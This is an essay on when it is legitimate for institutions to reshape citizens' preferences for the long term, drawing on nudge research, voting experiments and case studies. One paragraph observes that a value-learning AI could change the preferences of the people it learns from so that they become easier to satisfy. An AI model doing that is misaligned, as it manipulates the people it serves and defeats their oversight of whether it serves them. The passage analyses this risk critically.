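# Shaping preferences through institutions for the sake of the long run: when it is legitimate, and what it means for AI that learns human values

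## When an institution changes the preferences it is meant to count

People commonly judge political and economic institutions by how well they deliver what people want. Elections are supposed to turn voters' wishes into a government, and markets are supposed to move goods to the buyers who value them most. But institutions such as schools, tax rules, street plans and voting procedures also influence people's tastes and values, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design.

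The deliberate cases raise a problem of legitimacy, which is especially awkward when the aim is to benefit the distant future. People who are not yet born cannot vote, so reformers who worry about floods or debts fifty years away have a motive to make present voters care more about those problems. If the reformers succeed, the voters will approve of the result, and the reformers will cite that approval in their own defence, though it is not obvious that they are entitled to.

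### Preferences, beliefs and choices

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, which distinguishes it from a claim about facts and from a claim that one outcome is better in some impersonal sense. Preferences also differ from beliefs, which concern how the world is, and from choices, which are what people do. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), a survey of how markets and other institutions affect what people value, Bowles illustrates the difference with his own use of aspirin. He takes it because he dislikes pain and believes that aspirin relieves it. If he stopped believing this, he would stop taking aspirin, though he would dislike pain as much as ever.

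In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without any reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under his definition, nobody could distinguish a policy that changes what people want from one that changes only what they do.

A group that has to decide something must combine its members' preferences into one decision, a process theorists call preference aggregation. The simplest method for two options is majority rule, in which the option more people prefer wins. Each person's preference counts equally, wherever it came from.

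Most economists likewise take preferences as given. Bowles traces the habit to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing out of the earth fully grown, like mushrooms. Against this he sets the idea of endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that depend on the very institutions and policies under evaluation. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, give an example from transport research. People who move from a city with good public transport to a city built around the car tend to bring their habits along and own fewer cars. The habit outlasts the surroundings, which suggests that the first city changed what they wanted and not only what was convenient. (The studies do not settle whether the streets or the neighbours did the teaching.)

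### Helping people to their ends, and changing the ends

Nudges are among the mildest tools for influencing people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term. Schubert (2017), in *Exploring the (behavioural) political economy of nudging*, uses "choice architecture" to mean all the physical, institutional and psychological factors that bear on a choice. A nudge is any element of it, other than monetary incentives and the set of options, that somebody deliberately modifies to influence choices. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. The standard example is a default, the outcome a person gets by doing nothing.

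Thaler and Sunstein defend many nudges as helping people reach ends they already have. Their test is whether a nudge leaves people *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, the title of Sunstein (2017). Sunstein compares this help to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver, so the paternalism is about means. In one of his invented cases, a professor named Edna thinks that joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university starts to enrol its staff automatically, with a right to opt out. Smokers who wish they could quit are a similar case. Such cases may be common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70 percent said they did.

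Suppose instead that Edna wanted to spend her whole salary and the university tried to make her want to save. The comparison with the GPS would no longer hold, because the university would be choosing the destination as well as the route.

### A town votes on a flood wall

A hypothetical town of 100 adults can afford either to build a flood wall, which will mainly protect the people who live there fifty years from now, or to cut taxes. At first 40 residents want the wall and 60 want the tax cut. The council then offers a civic course on the town's future. It also adds a small contribution to a flood fund to every tax bill, and any resident can cancel the contribution by ticking a box. Afterwards 65 want the wall and 35 want the tax cut.

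| | Want the wall | Want the tax cut | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 40 | 60 | Tax cut |
| After the programme | 65 | 35 | Wall |

For simplicity, we assume that these are changes of preference: 25 residents came to care more about the people who will live there after them, and nobody learned anything new about the river or the price of concrete. This would be hard to establish in a real town. Mattauch and Hepburn, for instance, class defaults as influences on how people decide, not on their underlying preferences, so the tick-box alone might have changed what residents paid without changing what they wanted.

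The residents, the options and the voting rule are the same on both dates, yet majority rule gives opposite answers. The 65 votes for the wall are an ordinary democratic reason to build it now. But they are weak evidence that the council was right to run the programme, because without it there would be only 40 votes for the wall, which is not a majority.

Suppose a rival council had offered a course on household budgeting, made a yearly tax rebate the default, and raised support for the tax cut from 60 to 75. It too could have pointed to a contented majority. If two opposite programmes would both pass the same test, a council cannot use that test to decide which one to run.

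Let *P₀* be the residents' preferences before the programme, *P₁* their preferences afterwards, and *S* the programme that turns *P₀* into *P₁*. Judging *S* by a majority vote at *P₁* means judging it by preferences that *S* helped to form. Mattauch and Hepburn make the same complaint about policy evaluation in general, and they show that it applies well beyond voting. A welfare calculation would also have this problem, because it depends on how much people mind giving up the alternative. Residents who have come to care less about the tax cut will mind losing it less, so giving it up for the wall would count as a smaller loss after the programme than before.

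### What later approval can and cannot do

Sunstein runs into this circularity with his own test. In one scenario, his character Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage, likes it and has no interest in switching. In another, she is enrolled by default in an expensive plan with broad coverage and likes it just as much, so her approval can't show which default is better. Sunstein accepts this and concludes that whoever sets the default has to look into Mary's welfare directly, or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively.

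Sunstein still gives later approval a smaller role, which is to rule out designs that fail to win it. If a cafeteria gave its salads the best positions and customers then disliked them, the design would fail. Similarly, a council that campaigned for a year and still had only 45 residents in favor of the wall could hardly claim the town's approval. This test is sensible, but it becomes easier to pass as the designer's influence grows. Sunstein himself recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother.

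In the town, unlike in Mary's case, most of the benefit goes to people other than the voters. A seventy-year-old resident who switched to supporting the wall will probably never benefit from it. The council can hardly call its programme paternalism, about either means or ends, because it steers living people for the sake of others who have no vote. That may make its purpose more admirable, but it doesn't make the 65 votes any more independent of the programme.

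One possible standard for the council is what residents would want if they knew all the facts and reasoned without error. Sunstein and Thaler suggested a similar standard in 2003, but Schubert considers it unworkable. The town example shows one reason to doubt it. We assumed that the 60 who wanted the tax cut were not mistaken about the river. How much a flood in fifty years should weigh against money today depends partly on what a person cares about, so two well-informed residents can disagree about it indefinitely.

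The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the same coercive power produced it, as when a state uses compulsory schooling to indoctrinate children in its favour. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that this principle concerns the quality of people's reasons and does not reliably identify domination. A citizen may accept a state because its power over *other* people has become part of the citizen's own identity. The acceptance is then circular, although the state has not coerced that citizen. Aytac considers this a defect in the principle as a theory of state legitimacy.

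On Aytac's reading, the vote for the flood wall is not independent evidence for the programme, even though the council forced nobody into the course and perhaps wronged nobody. Williams's wording also leaves room for a justification, because he objected to accepting a claim when somebody's power is the *sole* reason for accepting it. Some residents may be able to explain why the wall is worth the money in terms that make sense to a neighbour who skipped the course. Such reasons might justify the programme, and they would have been available before anyone counted the second vote.

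### "Institutions shape preferences anyway"

Defenders of the council can reply that earlier taxes, schools and employers had already shaped the preferences of the 60 who first wanted the tax cut, and ask why the council's programme should be singled out. Sunstein (2015) makes this argument about nudges in *The Ethics of Nudging*. He calls it pointless to object to choice architecture as such, since governments, private firms and even the weather all influence what people choose.

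There is evidence that ordinary arrangements affect people's values too. Bowles cites an experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people tasks for less than four hours. The tasks shifted participants' attitudes on a range of apparently unrelated matters, including abstract values about the individual and society, though the experimenters never mentioned those matters. Bowles admits that little of the evidence on how economic institutions affect preferences would convince a confirmed sceptic, but he finds most of the effects plausible.

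The reply does refute one position, that the council should have left the residents' preferences untouched, because nobody can do that. If the council had done nothing, other influences would have kept shaping those preferences, and the tax bill has to either include the contribution by default or leave it out.

As a defence of the programme, though, the reply is incomplete. The council does no wrong merely by influencing preferences, since it cannot avoid doing so, but it could have avoided running this particular programme. It could have given the case for the tax cut equal time, made the contribution something residents had to sign up for, or offered no course at all. Parents cannot avoid influencing their children's tastes either, and few people think that this excuses whatever a parent does.

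Sunstein draws the same distinction. He thinks it is reasonable to object to particular nudges, but not to nudging in general. Mattauch and Hepburn hold that any decision about infrastructure will shape preferences, including a decision not to regulate. But they still ask whether society should try to change preferences and, separately, whether a government should have the instruments to do so. They see some good reasons to answer no to both.

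Deliberate influence also deserves suspicion because the people who exercise it have their own interests. An official who can create public approval, for example, has less to fear from voters. Schubert points out that nudges can alter preferences and even create new ones, and that self-interested policy makers may want to exploit this.

### What a judge of such a design has to ask

A value-learning AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on the result. It is in much the same position as the council because it can influence the people it learns from. High approval therefore cannot show whether the system served people's preferences or changed those preferences into ones it could serve more easily. Researchers have modelled the second possibility formally.

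Anyone judging such a design needs answers to five questions. They come in this order because it makes little sense to ask whether a change was for the better before knowing what changed.

1. What does the design change? The council may have altered what residents care about, or only what they believe or what they do when a form has a box on it.
2. Does it work? The town's numbers are invented. A real council would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the programme.
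3. Whose preferences should judge the result? The candidates include the residents as they were before the course, the same residents afterwards, and the people who will live behind the wall.
4. Are the means acceptable? A course that gives reasons and a default that relies on inattention might produce the same 65 votes and still deserve different verdicts.
5. Who may authorise them? The council acted on its own here. It could have asked the 100 residents beforehand whether they wanted a programme meant to change their minds.

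## Institutional designs meant to favour the long run, and what trials of them show

The council tried to win votes for its flood wall with a course and a default, but reformers have thought of many other ways to get governments to give more weight to the distant future. In *Representing future generations*, a talk on short-sighted politics, the philosopher Tyler John listed about forty and admitted that not many were very good. The designs differ in what they alter, which matters because a design that leaves people's preferences alone cannot easily create the approval that its supporters later cite for it.

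| Design | What it alters | Does it work by changing preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Age-weighted voting | How much each person's vote counts | No |
| Delayed enactment | The date on which a law takes effect | No, it relies on people's existing impatience |
| Defaults | What happens to people who do nothing | Not necessarily |
| Futures assemblies and deliberative polls | What participants hear and discuss | Possibly, along with their beliefs |
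| Speaking for future generations | Whose viewpoint participants take | Possibly, though perhaps only while the role lasts |

The last column describes how each design is supposed to work at first, but any institution that lasts may end up changing what people want.

### More votes for the young

Age-weighted voting gives younger citizens more votes than older ones. A simple scheme would give six votes to everyone aged 18 to 27, five to those aged 28 to 37, and so on down to one vote for those aged 68 and over. In the United States, this would lower the age of the median voter from about 55 to about 40. In the flood-wall town, suppose the 40 original supporters of the wall were also the 40 youngest adults. With two votes each, they would beat the other 60 residents by 80 votes to 60 without anyone changing their mind.

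The case for such schemes is that young people have longer to live, so they should want longer-term policies and vote accordingly. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John rejects this argument because the evidence makes him doubt that the young are more far-sighted. He doesn't think unequal votes are a decisive objection, partly because everybody would have the extra votes while young.

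One measure of far-sightedness is the subjective discount rate, which is how much less a person values a benefit the later it arrives. If the argument were right, this rate should rise with age. Of the studies John cites, five find that it does, six find that it falls and three find no relationship. Many of these studies used delays of less than a year. Three had horizons of at least ten years, and John sees no clear answer in those either, but all three are also on his list of studies in which the rate rises with age. The evidence on long delays may therefore support the argument a little more than he allows.

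In voting data, young people favour the long run only slightly more than old people do, if at all. Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues studied 305 Swiss referendums and found that a 20-year-old was 10 percent more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. They also found age gaps on matters such as unemployment benefits, but John points out that these reflect people's current needs, not how far ahead they look. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 Americans about a pension reform that would impose taxes and benefit cuts for either 5 or 40 years to prevent larger ones afterwards. Age had no detectable effect on the answers. People were less supportive because they doubted that the policy would work and that later politicians would stick to it.

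A personal stake in the future can lead people in laboratory experiments to leave more for it. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants a 50 percent chance of receiving a shared resource back in the next round. These participants left more for the future, except when the experimenters also played them the sound of people chatting. But a 50 percent chance of getting the resource back is a much stronger incentive than a young voter has to support a flood wall.

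The legal scholar Stephanopoulos (2025) defends a related scheme that does not need the young to be far-sighted. He would have young adults cast proxy votes for children, because they were children recently and would probably vote much as children would. However, this would represent people who are already alive, not those born fifty years from now. Age-weighting also has critics on democratic grounds. *Too old to vote?*, an analysis of such proposals, concludes that they are nearly inapplicable and would not hold up across different political settings.

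### A vote that binds everyone

A voting rule can also protect the future without favouring any age group. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Cooperating with the future*, using a game in which successive "generations" of five people drew on a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow. They recruited about 3,000 Americans online across all versions of the game and paid them according to what they took, so a purely selfish player would take 20.

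When players decided individually, 68 percent of them took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, but only 4 of the 18 games that reached a second generation still had a full pool, and none had one by the fourth. In another version, the players voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted.

A rough calculation helps show how much of this came from the rule itself. Suppose cooperators always take 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, one selfish player is enough to empty the pool, so if 68 percent of people cooperate, a random group of five will preserve it with probability 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent. Under the median vote, three cooperators are enough, so the probability rises to about 81 percent without any change in people's preferences.

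But behaviour changed as well. Under voting, 88 percent of players cooperated, which by the same calculation raises the pool's chance of surviving each generation to nearly 99 percent. With an 81 percent chance each generation, a pool would last 15 generations only about 4 percent of the time, while with the higher rate of cooperation it would last roughly four times in five.

Hauser and colleagues think that voting reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would not. If so, the vote changed their beliefs about other players without changing what they wanted. In a blog post about the experiment, Hauser and Rand left open whether the voting rule had instead made people feel more responsible for the future.

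The result depended on the vote binding every player. In a simulation based on real decisions, only 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations when three of the five players had to obey the vote, compared with 84 percent when all five did. Hauser and Rand describe the right kind of institution as a nudge, but a rule that overrides two dissenters isn't a nudge in the sense used here, because the dissenters cannot opt out. One reader of their post made much the same objection.

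The players also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool collapsed, which is rarely true of a fishery or the climate. Outside the game, Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after controlling for income and several other factors. This is a correlation, and it concerns present policies, so it can't show whether voting rules made anyone better off decades later.

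### Laws that start later

Legislators can also pass a law now and have it take effect in, say, ten years. Imagine a voter who gives full weight to this year's costs and benefits but half weight to those of any later year. A carbon tax would cost her 10 in its first year and bring benefits worth 15 afterwards. If the tax starts now, she values it at −10 + 7.5 = −2.5 and votes against it. If it starts in ten years, the cost also gets half weight, so she values the tax at −5 + 7.5 = +2.5 and votes for it, although she is as impatient as before.

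Rogers and Bazerman's *Future Lock-in* (2008) provides some evidence for this effect. People were more willing to choose what they thought they *should* choose when the choice would take effect later. But support for a proposal does not show that the law will survive until its starting date. When the ten years are up, the voter in the example will face the first calculation again and want to repeal the tax. The doubts about later politicians that Jacobs and Matthews found would apply especially strongly here, because the delay gives those politicians ten years to back out.

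Delay also moves the burden onto other people, since some who pay the tax in its first year will have been too young to vote when the legislature passed it. A government could use the same method to postpone the burden of a bad policy until its own voters have retired.

### John and MacAskill's reforms

*Longtermist institutional reform* (John and MacAskill, 2021) contains the best-known package of proposals. Longtermism is the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the very distant future. John and MacAskill start from three causes of short-sighted government, listed in Harris's *Summary* of the chapter. Politicians may not care about the distant future, they may not know how their policies will affect it, and even those who care and know may lose the next election if they act.

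Their first reform addresses the lack of knowledge. Research institutes inside government would study long-term trends and estimate the effects of policies, and the government would have to read and answer their recommendations. Politicians would have no say in whom the institutes hired. John cites Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures as a working example. The United States had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed in the 1990s.

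Experts can supply information but lack a popular mandate, which the second reform, a futures assembly, is meant to provide. It would be a permanent body of randomly selected citizens who represent future generations, question experts and choose their own agenda, each serving for perhaps two years. Because members would not stand for election, they would not need to raise campaign funds or please a party. The assembly could only advise, but John and MacAskill expect that politicians who ignored such a representative group would damage their reputations.

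Under the third reform, new legislation would need a posterity impact statement, modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Voters could punish a government whose statements looked bad, or the law could oblige the government to buy insurance against its riskier policies. John likes a British bill that proposed assessing effects over 25 years, but warns that a government could still delay bad effects until the twenty-sixth year.

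The most radical reform is a second legislative chamber for future generations, and every law would need the chamber's consent. Its members would be randomly selected citizens and experts, preferably fairly young. Their pensions would depend on how well their cohort had served future people, as judged decades later.

John later combined parts of this package into a youth assembly, in response to the poor evidence for age-weighted voting. Its members would be under 40 and would only advise. Thirty years later, a second assembly would decide their pension bonuses according to how their policies had turned out. A third assembly would decide the second's bonuses, so the second would have a reason to judge as the third would, and so on for each later assembly. John wants young members mainly because they will live long enough to receive the bonuses.

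This is an ingenious way to reward foresight, but it has the same problem as the council's second vote. Today's assembly could earn the bonus by helping future people, or by recommending schools and public campaigns that teach the next assembly to admire what it did. John acknowledges that the effect of the payments is uncertain even without such abuse, and in his talk he noted some evidence that public servants respond less to pay than to their own motivation.

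Most of the package works through information and incentives and leaves voters' preferences unchanged. But John also wants reforms to be powerful symbols of the importance of the future and to build a "long-termist political culture", which would mean changing what voters care about.

Ordinary citizens' assemblies provide some evidence for the package. John reports that Ireland's 100-member assembly led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and substantially shaped its climate plan. In a British climate assembly, 94 percent of members felt respected by fellow members who disagreed with them. These are good signs about influence and conduct, but we cannot tell from them whether the climate plan will have worked by 2050, or whether a permanent assembly would keep its influence once the novelty wore off.

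### What deliberation does to preferences

An assembly also changes its own members, and deliberative polls can measure how. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used such polls to study the structure of people's rankings. Suppose that our town must choose between a high wall, a low wall and a tax cut, and that its voters fall into three equal blocs:

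- The first ranks the high wall above the low wall, and the low wall above the tax cut.
- The second ranks the low wall above the tax cut, and the tax cut above the high wall.
- The third ranks the tax cut above the high wall, and the high wall above the low wall.

One majority prefers the high wall to the low wall, another prefers the low wall to the tax cut, and a third prefers the tax cut to the high wall. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

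The third bloc causes the problem by ranking the low wall, the compromise, last. If its members came to prefer the low wall to the high one, the options could be placed on a line from "high wall" to "tax cut" so that everyone liked options less the further they were from their favourite. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The low wall would then beat both alternatives, even though no bloc had changed its favourite.

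List and colleagues measured how close a group was to this condition by finding the largest share of its members whose rankings fitted a common line. That share tended to rise after deliberation. The rise was larger on less familiar issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The rise did not depend on people agreeing more about what to do.

This helps anyone who wants majority decisions to be coherent, but it is not evidence that deliberation favours the future, since a town could agree on the same line and still choose the tax cut. The reported rankings did change, though this may be partly because participants learned facts rather than because they came to care about different things.

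### Asking people to speak for future generations

Some Japanese researchers appoint a living person to represent people who do not exist yet. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested this on 180 students in chains of five groups of three. Each group chose between option A, which paid it 3,600 yen in the first round, and option B, which paid 2,700. Choosing A lowered both of the next group's possible payments by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. In seven of the twelve chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although this person's own pay still depended on the present group's choice.

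Groups with such a representative chose B 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) without one. The representatives also seem to have persuaded other members. Of the ordinary members in groups with a representative, 54 percent ended up favouring B, while 72 percent of students in the other chains favoured A. The difference was greatest in groups with at least one person whom a questionnaire had not classed as prosocial (inclined to help others and to share equally). Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the 9 without one.

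Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent and the effective sample was smaller than 60. Two of the seven chains with representatives supplied 9 of the 21 choices of B. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have tried to do what their professors seemed to want. The "future generations" were students already sitting in the waiting room. Nobody followed up with the students after they were paid, so we don't know whether they cared more about the future even a week later.

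Later tests have had mixed results. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had 42 people first imagine themselves in the next generation, say what they would want from the present one, and then make their real choice. They chose the sustainable option in 44.5 percent of cases, against 33.7 percent for 55 people who chose without this step. The difference is highly significant if all 3,492 choices are counted separately. But each person made 36 choices, so comparing the 97 individuals is more cautious, and on that test the difference is much less certain (p = 0.072).

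According to Shahen and colleagues, the original method of adding an imaginary future person to a group was not effective in Bangladesh, which is why researchers developed the version in which everyone takes the viewpoint of people in the future. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the Bangladeshi results differently, with a clear effect in rural areas and little in cities. They also cite an experiment in which the method failed to make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

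Their own survey is closer to a real policy question. They asked 950 people in Taiwan to choose between carbon taxes and no carbon tax. About half first imagined travelling to 2050 in a time machine, wrote down what they saw and then "returned" as representatives of future generations. This raised the probability of choosing a tax by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the tax. (Older respondents were slightly *more* likely to choose three of the four taxes, which does not help the case for giving the young more votes.)

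This increase is hard to interpret. The respondents had just accepted a role, and some may have answered as they thought a representative should. They received the same shopping voucher whatever they chose, and none had to pay the tax. To test whether their preferences had changed, researchers would have to ask them again after the role had ended, preferably when a real tax bill was due.

### Defaults, and how large the effects of nudges are

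There is much more field evidence on defaults and other nudges, but the published studies make them look more effective than they are. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 400 estimates and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such cheap interventions. But journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range that included zero. Effects also varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does little.

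Governments' own trials offer a check that does not depend on such a correction. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, with 23 million participants in total. The average nudge raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A council that planned its flood fund from the journal trials alone would probably overestimate how many people a nudge would sway.

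These averages combine defaults with reminders, redesigned letters and other measures, and some individual defaults have had very large effects. In *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) ran a randomised trial with about 42,000 German households on an electricity supplier's website. Of the households that signed a contract, 69 percent took green power when it was preselected, compared with 7 percent when they had to select it themselves.

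The effect of a default can last for years. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors*, followed customers in Switzerland after their suppliers had made renewable power the standard product. About 80 percent kept it, and this share stayed largely stable for at least four years. But customers may have kept it because they valued clean power or because they never thought about it. A green contract also doesn't necessarily reduce emissions, since a supplier may be able to fulfil it with power from plants that would have run anyway.

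Pension saving shows how a default can work well at first but achieve less in the long run. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86 percent among these employees, compared with 49 percent among those hired shortly before the change. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, examined nine such plans and accounted for job changes. Many workers leave before they are entitled to the employer's full contribution, and many withdraw their savings when they go. With these losses included, the paper estimates that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. This estimate is a projection from the behaviour of people who are still working, not a measurement of what they will have to live on in retirement.

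## How to tell a changed preference from a changed choice or belief

The Swiss customers who kept their default green power for years may or may not have come to care about it. Their behavior while the default is in place is not enough to tell.

Votes have the same problem, because they depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A resident of the flood-wall town might think there is a 20 percent chance of a great flood fifty years from now. If it came, the wall would save future residents 100 units of damage, but building it would cost people today 15 units. If she cares half as much about future residents as about present ones, the wall is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 units to her. That is less than it costs, so she votes for the tax cut.

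The council's course could win her vote in two ways. If it led her to give future residents a weight of 0.8, the wall would be worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 to her. If she still gave them a weight of 0.5 but came to believe that the chance of a flood was 32 percent, the wall would be worth 0.5 × 0.32 × 100 = 16. She votes for the wall in both cases, but what she cares about changes only in the first.

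In *Preference Change and Behavioral Ethics* (2021), Feldman and Kaplan cite Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, who argue that laws only give people new information and don't change their preferences.

### Four tests

**Removal.** If people keep behaving the same way after a rule is removed, they were not doing so only because of the rule. Feldman and Kaplan give the example of an employer who prefers not to hire people from a certain group. If she stops discriminating only because she fears a fine, she will start again when the inspectors leave, but she won't need inspecting if she has lost the preference.

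After a rule ends, some people may also keep behaving the same way out of habit, and others would have behaved that way anyway. Suppose 80 of the town's 100 residents pay into the flood fund by default. The council then abolishes the default and asks everyone to choose afresh, and 50 choose to pay. In a similar town that never had the default, 30 people choose to pay when asked. The default therefore had a lasting effect on about 20 of the 50, and some of those 20 may just be used to paying.

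The removal test can also miss a real change of preference. Feldman and Kaplan point out that an employer may sincerely stop preferring one group and still discriminate out of habit or unconscious bias.

**Transfer.** A new preference should show up in situations that the rule does not cover. The people who own fewer cars after moving away from a city with good public transport seem to pass this test, but they may have chosen that city for its trams because they already disliked driving. They may also have changed only their beliefs, since somebody who has learned how much a car costs to run will remember it elsewhere. In the flood-wall town, the council could test for transfer by asking residents to give to a flood fund for another town downstream. It should let them give in private, because otherwise some will give only to look as generous as their neighbours.

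**Information.** The judge gives people the correct facts and checks whether their view changes. If the true chance of a flood is 20 percent, the resident whose concern for future people has grown will still value the wall at 16, but the one who thought the chance was 32 percent will go back to 10. But people don't always believe corrections. A resident who overestimates the risk and distrusts the council's flood expert will keep voting for the wall, and will look like someone whose values have changed.

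**Payment.** People who really want something should be willing to give something up for it. This test identifies people who support a policy only in surveys, where they don't have to give anything up. But it doesn't show why people want something. A resident may pay a lot for the wall because she overestimates the risk of a flood or wants to impress her neighbours. Payment also depends on wealth, so a poor resident may care deeply and pay little.

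### East and West Germans after reunification

The end of East Germany was like a removal test on a whole country. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) examined whether four decades of communism had changed what people wanted from government. They used a large household survey in which people said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care, with answers ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces". East Germans favored a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and the difference was especially large among older people.

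*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) repeated this analysis with added answers from 2017, accounting for differences in age, income, education and employment. In 1997, East Germans were 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say the state should be wholly or mostly responsible for helping people, depending on who needed the help. By 2002, these gaps had shrunk by 3.6 to 6.5 points. The original study had estimated that they would close within 20 to 40 years.

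After 2002 the gaps closed much more slowly. At the 2002 to 2017 pace, East and West Germans would have agreed about the unemployed by 2025, but would not agree about the sick until 2115. Most of the narrowing after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones. On average, the views of individual East and West Germans did not converge significantly in that period.

The difference also appears among people who never lived under the regime. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with East German parents were more likely to favour the state, wherever they themselves lived. This is good evidence that the difference was passed on, and it suggests that an institution can influence preferences long after it has gone.

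But communism may not have been the cause. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) showed that many social and economic differences between the two sides of the later border already appear in data from before the Second World War. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. A fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not a random sample of the population.

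Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that views differed more among people who had lived longer under the two systems, and that individuals' views converged after reunification. But migration could also help explain the first pattern. The East Germans who had lived longest under communism were also old enough to have fled before 1961. If those who left tended to favour markets, the older people who stayed would look especially pro-state. The second pattern is harder to explain by pre-existing differences, although individuals' views converged significantly only in the early period.

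Economic conditions since 1990 also explain part of the gap. When Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for regional unemployment, their estimates of the East German effect in 1997 fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

It is also unclear who moved towards whom, since West Germans became more favourable to the state between 1997 and 2017. *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?* (Griaznova, 2025) therefore studies migrants, who are too few to have much influence on German opinion. Polish migrants soon resembled native West Germans, partly because of the kind of people who chose to move. Migrants from Russia and Kazakhstan, mostly ethnic Germans with a legal right to settle, adapted more slowly and moved away from West German views on some questions. This fits the idea that people carry attitudes from one system into another, but the samples were small, with only 140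 observations for Kazakhstan.

Participants in these studies did not receive correct information or have to pay for what they wanted. An East German pensioner may want the same secure old age as a West German pensioner but trust private insurers less, which would be a difference of belief. The evidence suggests that communism probably did change what some people wanted, but we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from this.

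### China's new politics textbooks

Nobody divided Germany to teach its people to like the welfare state, but the case is not purely one of side effects. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought the cause could be indoctrination in schools or getting used to a large public sector.

China's education ministry reformed the high-school curriculum to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, tested whether the new politics textbooks had this effect. Provinces introduced the textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, starting each time with students entering high school, so students one year apart studied different books.

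Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared how attitudes changed between year groups in provinces that had switched textbooks with how they changed between the same year groups elsewhere. If trust in officials rose by five points where the textbooks changed and by one point where they didn't, the estimated effect of the textbooks would be four points. This method removes lasting differences between provinces and any trend that affected all students alike.

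The new books often shifted students' views in the direction the government wanted. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. Attitudes on these subjects moved by about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. Across all the questions, the median persuasion rate was 8 percent, meaning that about 8 in every 100 students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view adopted it because of the books.

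The reform also aimed to make students care more about the environment, which matters most for the distant future, but it failed. Their answers moved slightly in the other direction, though not significantly. Cantoni and colleagues suggest students may have thought that protecting the environment would hold back economic growth, another government priority. Even a state with great control over its schools could not reliably teach this preference.

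Cantoni and colleagues checked whether students were just repeating what the books had taught them to say. The questions did not resemble exam questions, and students answered privately online. On a five-point scale of trust in local government, the most common answer was 3 under both curricula, but the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not rise. The effects were not significantly different for students who disliked risk, who had more reason to give safe answers. These findings make it unlikely that students were only giving exam answers, though some may still have learned which opinions were safe to express.

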